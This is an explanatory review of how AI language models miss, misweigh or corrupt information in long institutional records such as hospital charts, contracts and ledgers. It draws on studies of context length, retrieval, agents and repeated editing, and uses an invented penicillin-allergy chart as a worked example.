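# How AI systems fail on long, messy institutional records

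## What institutional records are like and how AI systems read them

An institutional record is the set of documents that an organisation keeps about a person, a contract, a case or a system. Examples include hospital charts, court files, contracts with their amendments, accounts and server logs. Many people write the record over many years, for different readers. A nurse writes for the next shift, a billing clerk for the insurer and a lawyer for a hearing. Organisations now use large language models, programs that take in and produce text, to do some of the reading. At Duke University's hospitals, 2,635 users gave a system called Scout 80,465 tasks in the 11 months to August 2026, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Each task was a question or instruction about a single patient's chart.

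On long records, language models can leave out something the record contains or rely on an entry that a later one has replaced. These errors matter at least as much as invented facts, the best-known fault of language models, and the resulting answers read as smoothly as correct ones.

### What makes the records hard

Hospital charts are a good example of these difficulties because researchers have measured their length. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to emergency physicians in one large American health system. In 2006, when the electronic record opened, the median patient arrived with 5 notes. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words. Between January 2022 and January 2023, 19% of emergency visits came with a chart longer than *Moby Dick* (206,052 words), and 3.7% with one longer than *War and Peace* (561,304 words). The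 full charts are even longer, because these counts leave out laboratory and radiology reports and everything that other hospitals wrote. Another 6.4% of visits had an empty chart because the patient was new to the system and their medical history was elsewhere.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the 33 billion words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's notes and half from someone else's. Records can also have many authors. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* covers 2.7 million notes written by 6,228 authors in 46 specialties at a single medical centre.

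Copied text wastes the reader's time, and it can also mislead, because a sentence can go out of date without anything in its wording showing it. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied text in 173 intensive-care notes from 2022 against orders, medication records and imaging reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. In one, a doctor had carried forward a statement that the patient was improving and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug. The patient had since got worse and the team had restarted the drug.

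The format of records causes further problems. Facts about a single allergy may be spread across the allergy list, laboratory results, tables of bedside measurements and free-text notes. Molloy, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* that the other sources are not connected to the allergy list. Records from other hospitals often arrive as faxed scans. *Salience of Medical Concepts of Inside Clinical Texts and Outside Medical Records* describes patients with massive outside records, which staff at worst skim, missing useful information. Scanning can also destroy content. In the hospitals studied in *Using the Global Trigger Tool in surgical and neurosurgical patients*, red ink and pencil sometimes disappeared from scanned pages and handwriting was often illegible, so reviewers could not assess some items.

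In most records, a correction adds an entry without erasing the old one everywhere. Monday, Goteti and colleagues (2022), in *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled*, followed 81 patients after a specialist had examined their supposed penicillin allergy and removed it from the chart. Staff put the allergy back in 19 of them (23%). In 18 of those 19 cases nobody acknowledged the earlier removal, and only one patient had had a reaction that prompted the new entry. The reinstated allergy then appeared in a median of 17 further notes per patient. This is a small group from one centre, and Molloy and colleagues cite lower rates of 6.6% to 7.5% from other studies. They also describe how data exchange with another hospital can offer the deleted allergy to a clinician again without relying on anyone's memory.

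### Three ways of reading

Language models process text in tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word. Clinical text takes more tokens per word. In Patterson and colleagues' count, the median chart from 2022 had 98,308 tokens, or about 0.6 words per token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory.

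Context windows have grown quickly. In May 2024, Patterson and colleagues cited GPT-4 Turbo's limit of 128,000 tokens as an example of the constraint. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a window of one million tokens, which the company estimates at about 555,000 English words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. For about 96% of Patterson and colleagues' emergency patients, all of the patient's notes would fit in a window of this size.

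The simplest method is to put **the whole record** into the context window with the question, but whatever does not fit is lost. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 Stanford patients who had between 102 and 9,319 notes each, and the oldest fact needed for an answer could lie 7.2 million tokens back. When a chart is too long, a system usually keeps the newest notes and drops the rest. Scans are subject to a separate limit, since Anthropic's models accept at most 600 images or PDF pages per request. Even when the whole record fits, accuracy tends to fall as the input grows.

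Price is also a reason to give a model only part of a record. OpenAI doubles the input rate of GPT-6 Astra for requests above 272,000 tokens, so a single question about a 900,000-token record costs about $18 for the input alone. At Duke, tasks that searched a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, against $0.13 for tasks limited to the last 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke gradually replaced the all-time option with a two-year window. Yeh and colleagues did not set out to measure how this change affected the answers.

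**Retrieval** means searching the record and giving the model only the parts the search selects. Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) built a typical version in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*. They cut the notes of each hospital stay into overlapping pieces of 128 tokens. A small second model turned each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same with a short query such as "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" The main model (o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-R1) received only the 20, 40 or 60 pieces whose numbers were closest to the query's, out of a stay that could run to 1.4 million tokens. When listing the patient's scans and X-rays from 60 pieces, the models came within six points out of 100 of their score with up to 128,000 tokens of notes. When naming the main diagnoses, where no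 single query describes what to look for, they mostly did slightly worse with retrieved pieces than with an equal amount of recent notes.

Similarity search can fail because how closely a passage matches a query is an unreliable guide to its relevance. Nakajima (2026) observes in *MedBeads* that a withdrawn diagnosis may still match a query very well, while the laboratory result that makes a drug unsafe may share no words with the drug's name. A model that receives the diagnosis but not the laboratory result can still write a coherent answer.

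An **agent** is a model that works in steps. It runs a search or opens a document, uses the result to choose the next step, and eventually stops and answers. Scout works this way. Other agents read the record chunk by chunk and keep running notes. Unlike the other two methods, an agent can follow a lead, but it can also stop too early or never run the one search that mattered. Running notes also lose detail, because an agent may leave out a line that looks trivial in the third chunk but would have explained something in the thirtieth. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested agents on artificial charts and allowed them 40 actions per case. Diagnosis was the only task on which all three models tested did better as agents than when they received the relevant chart in a single prompt. Failed sessions accumulated 145,000 input tokens on average, compared with 60,000 for successful ones. It is hard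 to say whether the extra input caused the failures, since difficult cases require more searching anyway.

Cahoon and colleagues compared the methods on 508 questions and nine models. Retrieval by meaning matched or beat filling the context window with recent notes, and used 69% fewer tokens. Agents did not improve on retrieval. With Claude Opus 4.7, a strong model from early 2026 that is no longer Anthropic's newest, the agent surfaced fewer of the expected facts than the recent-notes method.

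### One chart, four points of loss

A small invented chart makes it easier to see where a fact can go missing.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | A clinic nurse enters in the allergy list: "Penicillin: rash" |
| May 2022 | Allergy clinic letter: the patient took a full test dose under observation and had no reaction; the clinic removes the allergy from the list |
| June 2024 | An emergency doctor's note contains the line "Allergies: penicillin (rash)", copied from the old entry |

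In March 2026 a doctor asks whether the patient may have amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Based on these entries, the answer is yes, because a supervised test is better evidence than a reported rash. The 2024 line is not evidence, because it is a copy that records no new reaction.

Suppose first that the 2022 letter is **never read**, meaning that its text never reaches the model. A two-year window like the one Duke adopted, counted back from March 2026, would include the copied line from 2024 but exclude the test that refutes it. Retrieval could also miss the letter if the query is "penicillin allergy" and the letter mentions only a "test dose", because the two allergy lines would rank high and the letter would fall below the cutoff. The letter would also go unread if it was stored as a scan that the software never turned into text.

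A letter can also be **read but not found**. In this case, the whole chart, including the letter, is in the context window, but the model still bases its answer on the two lines that name penicillin and a rash. It misses the decisive sentence among several hundred thousand words.

Third, all three entries may be **found but wrongly weighed**. The model treats the 2024 note as the current state because it is the newest, or counts two entries for the allergy against one. Trusting the latest entry is often sensible, and it would have been right here if the emergency doctor had seen a fresh rash. But a reader has to work out where the 2024 note came from to apply that rule properly.

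Finally, the system can **find the test but not report it**. For example, an agent's working notes list the negative test from 2022, but its summary for the doctor includes only "Allergies: penicillin (2019)", so the doctor cannot tell that the system found the later result.

All four routes can end in the same advice, that the patient is allergic and needs another drug, so the advice alone doesn't show which one produced it. The routes need different repairs. For example, a larger context window helps if a letter lay outside the old window, but not if the model read the letter and weighed it wrongly. To tell the routes apart, an investigator needs a log of the text that went into the model and of the steps between that text and the advice.

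The advice looks cautious, but it can worsen the patient's care. Molloy and colleagues report that more than 95% of patients with a penicillin label can take penicillins without an adverse reaction, and that needless labels lead to poorer treatment and longer hospital stays. If the 2024 note had recorded a real new reaction and the system had lost that information instead, it would have made the opposite error, which could have injured the patient.

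### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Suppose a complete answer about the invented chart needs three facts: the penicillin allergy entered in 2019, the negative test in 2022, and the repetition of the allergy in 2024. A system returns four statements: the chart lists a penicillin allergy from 2019, a 2024 note repeats it, the patient has asthma, and the patient takes a blood pressure tablet. Suppose the last two are also true and come from other pages of the chart.

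Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the items a system should find that it does find. Here it is two out of three, or 67%. Precision is the share of flagged items that were rightly flagged, here two out of four, or 50%. The missing test is an omission. If the system had written that the patient had a second rash in 2024, that would be a commission error, because the chart contains no such rash. Asthma and the tablet are in the chart, but they lower precision because they should not have been flagged. Cahoon and colleagues found the same pattern on a large scale. Precision never rose above 0.63, yet in a sample of 50 questions 99.2% of the statements were faithful to the chart. The best recall was 0.78, again from Claude Opus 4.7, and they conclude that omission was the dominant failure.

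The answer is wrong despite its recall of 67%, because the missing fact decides the matter and recall counts every fact equally. Average recall also doesn't show how many answers are complete. If a system found each needed fact with a probability of 0.78, independently of the others, it would find all of five facts (the median number in Cahoon and colleagues' answers) about 29% of the time (0.78⁵). Misses probably cluster in difficult charts, so the true share of complete answers may well be higher, but it would still be below the average recall.

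How much this matters depends on the question. One passage answers "When did staff first record a penicillin allergy?", and once a system has found the 2019 entry, it can ignore almost everything else. Other questions, including 232 of Cahoon and colleagues' 508, require combining a handful of passages. A full-record review differs from both because its answer depends on everything in the record. "May this patient have amoxicillin?" becomes a full-record review when the doctor wants to know that nothing in the chart rules the drug out. The 2022 letter supports a yes, but a severe reaction noted on any other page would overturn that answer, and no single passage states that there is no such note.

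In this kind of review, a search that finds nothing is evidence only to the extent that it covered the record. Nakajima therefore proposes that a system should list every entry it left out for lack of space or permission, and should treat the token limit as a safety issue. The proposal comes with working software and a trial conversion of 1,135 synthetic patient records, but Nakajima has not yet tested whether it reduces errors in a model's answers.

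## Experiments on the length of the input and the position of a fact

Long records are usually difficult in other ways too. A ten-year chart contains more copied text and more changes of treatment than a one-year chart, and often describes a sicker patient. A model may therefore do worse on the longer chart for reasons other than its length. To separate these causes, researchers keep the question and the needed facts the same and change only the amount of surrounding text or the position of the facts.

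### Adding text without adding difficulty

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one sentence in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. By mid-2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on the simple version. In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tried harder versions on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. The testers also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. For example, when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the input.

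A wrong answer in such a test can mean that the model never found the sentence, or that it found it and failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured the two separately. They took short problems, put the facts first and the question last, and inserted filler in between. In one task, the model had to add the values of three variables from a list of 50. The others were school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming problems. To test whether the model could find the text, they had it copy out the facts and the question word for word in a separate run. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, copied 97% of the exam questions exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 points lower with the filler.

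Du and colleagues then changed the filler to rule out one possible explanation at a time. In the last condition they masked the filler, so the model could not use it, but kept the facts and the question in the same positions.

| Condition | Explanation it is meant to rule out | Points lost at 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between facts and question | The model cannot find the facts (if copying stays accurate) | 12.3 to 85.0 |
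| Whitespace between facts and question | The content of the filler distracts the model | 7.0 to 48.0 |
| Whitespace first, then facts and question together | The facts are too far from the question | 7.1 to 20.0 |
| Masked filler between facts and question | The model attends to the filler in any way | 7.9 to 50.0 |

The ranges cover the four tasks and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The paper's headline range of 13.9% to 85% matches the results with essays as filler, and losses were smaller with whitespace. Copying also got worse in some of the cases with the largest losses. On the sums, where Llama lost 85 points, its rate of exact copies fell from 100% to 83%. The exam questions are therefore better evidence than the sums that a model can find everything it needs and still answer wrongly.

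Two of the three larger commercial models had much steadier scores. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and at most 7 points on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points and gained 6.2 on school mathematics. The third, a Claude model, reportedly lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, more than either small model lost with whitespace. That figure may be a misprint, because the same table lists identical results for Claude on the sums and the programming problems.

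### Length or competition

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that length does little harm when a model only has to look up a fact. Five very small open models had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and give the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence) or competing (other sentences about secret codes). Liu kept the total length and the sentence's position the same in both cases. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code in at least 96% of trials at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing text, it did so in only 11% to 21%.

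Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right in 97% to 100% of trials without such a sentence and in 25% to 52% of trials with at least one. Sentences about the codes of other things made hardly any difference.

Liu's explanation is based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. Every token receives a weight, and its share of attention is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

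share of the fact = w / (w + W)

Here w is the weight of the needed fact and W is the combined weight of everything else. In an invented example, if the fact has a weight of 100 and each of 30,000 neutral tokens has a weight of 0.0001, then W is 3 and the fact gets 97% of the attention. Adding three rival statements with a weight of 100 each cuts its share to 25%, although the text is hardly longer. Over 126,473 trials, the measured share explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the right answer, while the length of the text explained between 2% and 8%. Liu measured attention without changing it, so these figures show that a falling share is associated with failure, but not whether it causes failure.

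As Liu describes the task, nothing in the text shows which of two codes for the river is right. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would be right half the time when there is one rival. The results therefore measure the effect of contradictions more than a failure to find things. Chroma's distractors are better evidence that competing text harms a search with a definite answer, because a careful reader can tell a professor from a classmate. Institutional records contain both kinds of competition. In the invented penicillin chart, the copied line from 2024 contradicts the allergy clinic's letter, but the dates and the test result show which one to believe.

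Liu also repeated the masking experiment. The loss reappeared on exam questions, at 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. On the secret codes, masking a neutral text of 32,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, but the same text caused no loss when visible. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that does not occur in training, so some of the loss probably comes from the gap. Whitespace is also an unusual input. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of exam questions correctly without filler, 57.5% with neutral text that brought the input to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% with whitespace up to the same length.

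The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Du and colleagues mostly tested problems that require reasoning from facts, whereas Liu mostly tested looking up a fact and accepts that length may still harm reasoning. Liu's results weaken the case for using whitespace and masking to measure the effect of length alone. The losses with essays still stand, but essays can distract the model as well as lengthen the input. Neither paper tests reasoning problems surrounded by neutral, visible text at 30,000 tokens or more, which would settle the matter.

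When an AI system looks up a fact in a patient's chart, such as the date an allergy was first recorded, the main risk is therefore another entry with a different date. When a question also requires reasoning, irrelevant pages may lead to a wrong answer even if they don't contradict each other.

### Where in the record the fact stands

Accuracy can also depend on where in the input a fact appears. The best-known case is the "lost in the middle" effect, which Nelson Liu and colleagues described in 2024, as Basu recounts in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). The models they tested answered questions from a set of documents, and accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input. In the middle, it was up to about 20 points lower. The proposed cause is again attention. If tokens near the two ends attract a larger share of it, less is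 left for a fact in the middle. Du and colleagues cite work that traces such preferences to training. The effect is not universal, since Chroma placed its hidden sentences at 11 positions and found no notable variation.

Basu looked for the effect in real patient records from Stanford. Clinicians had written questions and reference answers for these records, and Basu could locate the answer on the patient's timeline for 270 patient-question pairs. Six models from around 2023 had answered the questions, including versions of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token context window and the small open model Vicuna. Basu divided each timeline into tenths and calculated accuracy for the answers located in each tenth.

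Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, for answers between 20% and 30% of the way through the record, and lowest, at 37.6%, for answers between 70% and 80%. The paper puts this 21.9-point gap first. Average accuracy was 43.2% for answers in the middle of the record (from 30% to 70%) and 45.2% for answers elsewhere in the record, a gap of only 2.0 points.

Both figures come from the same answers, but only the second tests whether accuracy is lower for facts in the middle than for facts near the edges. The best and worst tenths both lie outside the band that Basu counts as the middle, so the gap between them does not show a dip in the middle. Picking the best and worst after seeing all ten results also guarantees a gap. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 7 points for each of these two tenths. If all ten had that standard error and the same true accuracy, the best and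 worst would still differ by about 21 points on average (3.08 standard errors), so chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one Basu found.

Basu prefers the larger figure because the worst case can harm a patient, whatever the average is. That reasoning depends on the same tenth also being the worst in a new set of patients, which the data don't establish. The average record also had about 78,000 tokens, more than twice what even the GPT-4 versions could take in at once. For many patients, part of the record therefore cannot have reached the model, and a fact's place on the timeline was not its place in the input. Truncation may have caused some of the errors that look like position effects.

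### Short and long records from a Finnish hospital region

Models appeared to cope better with length in a test on Finnish records. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) put 1,664 questions to 14 open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers. The questions concerned 183 patients who had undergone screening or treatment for breast cancer, and each model received the whole record without a search step. The researchers then split the questions into four equal groups by record length.

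| Model | Accuracy, shortest quarter | Accuracy, longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96.9% | 91.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3% | 40.6% |
| Poro-2-70B | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| Poro-2-8B | 74.5% | 0.9% |

The best models lost only a few points of accuracy. Part of this loss may not be due to length, because the four groups contain different patients and a different mix of questions, as Saukkoriipi and colleagues point out. The kind of question mattered more than length. Averaged over the models, accuracy ranged from 93.7% on the easiest question to 62.8% on whether the patient had received treatment before surgery, which requires combining entries from different dates.

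The accuracy of the two Poro models, which specialise in Finnish, collapsed on the longest records because these exceeded the models' limit of 8,192 tokens. The other models' accuracy declined gradually, for a different reason. The paper's main ranking lists Poro-2-70B at 90.6% accuracy, but the researchers scored it only on a subset of 955 questions chosen to fit within the limit. A hospital that chose the model based on this figure could easily miss that it is useless for the longest charts.

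The good results don't show that length no longer matters. The longest of these records had 26,739 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the median chart that Patterson and colleagues measured in American emergency departments. The hospital region had also removed information unrelated to breast cancer before handing over the data, so the records probably contained fewer passages that could be mistaken for the right one than an ordinary chart does.

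### Giving the model less to read

If extra text does harm, one remedy is to remove it before the model answers. Du and colleagues had the model recite the passages relevant to the question, then gave a fresh session only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reciting also added 5.6 points when there was no filler, so only part of the gain came from shortening the input. GPT-4o, which was already good at long inputs, gained at most 4 points on a standard set of questions about collections of documents.

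Recitation works only if the first step finds the right passages. On that standard set, the open models often failed to find them, and Du and colleagues report that this pushed accuracy below what the models reached without recitation. The method suits questions that depend on a few passages, such as when a diagnosis was made. It is risky for a full-record review, because the second session has only the recited text, which doesn't show whether the first session left anything out.

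Splitting the record is an alternative that keeps every page in play. One session reads each chunk, and a final session merges the partial results. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, describe the outcome as a product of three factors:

share of the ideal score that survives = task × merging × reading

The task factor falls below one when the answer depends on connections between chunks that the partial results cannot capture. The merging factor reflects mistakes in combining the results, and the reading factor reflects mistakes within the chunks. With invented values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the system keeps 77% of the ideal score. Splitting is worthwhile in this example if a single session reading everything at once would keep less than 77%.

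Xu and colleagues tested whether splitting a long text into chunks helps models, using GPT-4o and other models from 2024 on six tasks with texts of 128,000 tokens. Chunk size hardly mattered when the models looked up a value by its key. Splitting helped with answering questions, summarising, and tasks such as finding the second-smallest number in a long list. On these tasks, weaker models that worked in chunks often beat GPT-4o reading the whole text. Splitting failed when the models had to infer things about the characters in a long dialogue, because the clues were spread over the entire script.

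They also prove that, beyond some length, splitting the text must work better than giving it all to a single reader, provided that the single reader's losses grow faster than in proportion to the text's length while the losses per chunk stay bounded. The proof does not determine that length, which may be far beyond 128,000 tokens for current models. In their tests, the best chunk size ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and task.

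The result can depend on what each session is told to return from its chunk. To find the second-smallest number in a list, every session must return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the two smallest in the whole list may be in the same chunk. In the invented penicillin chart, suppose that one chunk contains the allergy clinic's letter and another the copied line from 2024, and that each session returns a plain list of current allergies. The first list is empty and the second includes penicillin, so the merged list includes it too. If each session instead returns every statement about an allergy with its date and source, including negative tests, the final session has the information it needs to resolve the conflict.

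### Errors that build up during editing

Organisations also let AI systems change their records, for instance to reorganise a set of accounts. A model that edits a document has to make the requested change correctly and preserve everything else. In April 2026, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 professional fields from accounting to music notation.

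The test relies on edits that can be undone. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write a reference answer. A separate program for each field compares the contents of the two versions and ignores harmless changes, such as a different order of ingredients in a recipe. Each workflow has ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The documents are short, at about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files it does not need.

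After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. These were the best of 19 models, and on average they had corrupted about 25% of the content. The loss averaged 1.4% per edit but was uneven. In many round trips the document came back almost intact, and in a few it lost 10 points or more. These large failures accounted for about 80% of the damage for GPT-5.4. Only 14% of its workflows had one within the first two edits, but 55% had one by the end, so a user who checks the first few results carefully may see nothing wrong.

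Longer documents and irrelevant files both lowered scores, and the effects grew with more edits. With documents of 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after 20. With documents of 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1% after two edits and 59.9% after 20. Removing the unneeded files raised its score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help, and GPT-5.4's final score with them was 68.3%. Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up, however, and expect that better ones are possible.

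The strongest models mostly altered content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it. Alterations are arguably harder to spot, since a ledger with a wrong amount has as many lines as a correct one. Results also varied by field. Most of the models could edit Python code almost without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the study's threshold of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well information is preserved. The percentages apply to this artificial chain of edits and are not error rates for ordinary office use.

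They also come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and progress has been fast. The tested version of GPT-4o, released 16 months before that of GPT-5.4, preserved only 14.7% of the content. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, ranks more recent models on its *DAYJOB* page, but on a different task, in which agents have to follow long company policies while they work with internal tools. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1% and Gemini 4 Argon with 36.6%. Long instructions evidently still cause trouble for some of the newest models, but the ranking does not compare long and short versions of the same task, so it cannot show how much of the trouble is due to length.

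## Patient histories: questions across admissions and NHS medication reviews

Some questions about a patient concern a single hospital stay, such as why the doctors stopped a drug. Others require comparing several stays, such as whether a disease has got worse. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) introduces a benchmark with both kinds, based on the de-identified records of 100 patients. A language model turned each stay into a conversation between a doctor and the patient, and each patient's conversations were joined in date order to form one long history. These histories are probably tidier than real charts, but each answerable question comes with a list of the stays that contain the evidence, so testers know how far back a system has to look.

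Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, put 1,000 of these questions to four small open models: Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.2 3B. The histories averaged 29.5 admissions. The researchers compared five ways of choosing what the model sees:

- Full history: everything, cut off where the model's context window ends.
- Recent stays: the latest stays word for word, up to about 7,000 tokens.
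- Passages: overlapping pieces of the conversations, ranked by how closely their meaning matches the question, up to the same limit.
- Facts: statements that a small model extracted beforehand, at most ten per stay, ranked in the same way and up to the same limit.
- Passages and facts: the best matches from both collections in alternation, up to the same limit.

Another language model marked the answers. A second judge agreed with it in 78.7% of cases, and no clinician checked either of them.

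On the 714 questions answerable from the history, the four models averaged 63.1% with passages and facts and 44.8% with the full history. Most of this gap comes from Mistral 7B, which produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when given the full history. The researchers counted the missing answers as wrong. The other three models averaged 61.8% and 57.4%, respectively. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of these three models.

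| Type of question | Full history | Recent stays | Passages | Facts | Passages and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stay: reason for a treatment decision | 72 | 52 | 80 | 62 | 82 |
| One stay: medical reasoning | 67 | 40 | 73 | 56 | 74 |
| Several stays: comparison | 55 | 41 | 55 | 42 | 55 |
| Several stays: how often something happened | 43 | 35 | 44 | 35 | 47 |
| Several stays: course of an illness | 50 | 33 | 48 | 43 | 51 |

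Retrieving passages clearly helped with questions about one stay. When the answer required several stays, giving the model the full history worked about as well as the best retrieval method. Larger context windows might have improved the full-history results, because Qwen3-8B could take in only 32,000 tokens, less than the average history. Reducing each stay to ten facts lowered accuracy on every type of question, presumably because any detail left out of the ten was unavailable for later questions.

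Questions that span more than one hospital stay are also hard for stronger models. In the original benchmark, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about a single stay but only 39.9% of questions across stays. GPT-5.1 was a leading model in late 2025, and newer models have since replaced it.

### Two kinds of recency bias

A system can give recent entries too much weight for two reasons. Its designers may have built it to keep only recent entries, so the model never receives the rest. Or the model may receive everything and still give more weight to the text that comes last. A longer window would help only in the first case.

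The recent-stays method has the first problem by design. Its limit covered about a fifth of the average history, or roughly the last six stays. Akinrele and colleagues grouped the questions by how many stays from the end of the history the evidence appeared.

| Model | Recent stays, evidence 0–2 stays back | Recent stays, evidence 21 or more back | Passages (alone or with facts), evidence 21 or more back |
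|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3% | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.8% | 39.8% | 59.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.9% | 53.8% | 62.8% |

The last two columns cover the same questions, so the gap between them is better evidence than the drop from the first column to the second, which cover different questions. Accuracy also declined with distance when the models received passages, and Llama was the only model whose decline was significantly steeper with recent stays. Models given recent stays still answered a third to a half of the most distant questions correctly. Later stays may repeat many of the older facts, or the models may have guessed well.

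Myers and colleagues measured the same problem on real hospital notes. They asked o4-mini to list a patient's scans and X-rays. When it was given the most recent 8,000 tokens, 79% of the entries it listed were correct, but it found only 13% of the scans. With 60 retrieved passages, a similar amount of text, it found 65%. A doctor reading the first list would see mostly correct entries and no sign that most of the scans were missing.

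A tester has to show a model the same conflicting entries in a different order to detect the second kind of bias. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) did this with artificial data, pairing each series of 16 risk readings with a written summary that pointed to the opposite outcome. Seven small open models had to predict whether the next reading would be high or low, and only one of the two sources was right. Nearly all the models did better when the correct source came second. Order generally still mattered when both sources had timestamps, although Gemma 2 remained accurate in either order. The newer source was always correct in the timestamped trials, so those trials can't show whether models trust newer entries too much.

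Results from other experiments are mixed. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), GPT-4o often favoured the last of several contradictory sources, whereas Llama models favoured the earlier ones, and order made little difference to Gemma models and o3-mini. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports that shuffling the evidence in diagnostic cases changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes, but some of those runs ended before the model had received all the shuffled evidence. Where both runs had received the same evidence, the outcome changed in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases for all models but one. This shows that order affects the outcome, but not that later evidence has more influence.

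A preference for recent dates is separate from a preference for text that comes last. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), seven models tended to rank passages higher when the testers added a newer date to the unchanged text. Charts are usually in date order, so the newest entry also comes last, and a model's ordinary mistakes don't show which preference caused them.

None of these experiments rearranged conflicting entries in a full-length patient chart, so there is little evidence that models overrate entries placed late in such charts. The effect also seems to depend on the model. Akinrele and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall significantly faster with distance when models had the full history than when they had passages, but they did not test conflicting entries, so their results do not settle the question.

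### When the full record beats retrieval

Myers and colleagues also had the models reconstruct which antibiotics a patient had received and when. All three models did slightly better at naming the drugs with 60 retrieved passages than with up to 128,000 tokens of notes. For the dates, long inputs worked better, at least with o4-mini. Its dates had an average overlap with the infection specialists' dates of 0.66 (1 is a perfect match) with up to 64,000 tokens of notes, compared with 0.59 with retrieved passages. Doubling the limit to 128,000 tokens reduced the overlap to 0.61.

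An error analysis of this task found that the search, when limited to 20 passages, missed useful information for 32% of the drugs. For 22.4% of the drugs, some of the needed information was missing from the full notes, so neither a better search nor a longer input could recover it. The most common reason was that the patient had been transferred from another hospital.

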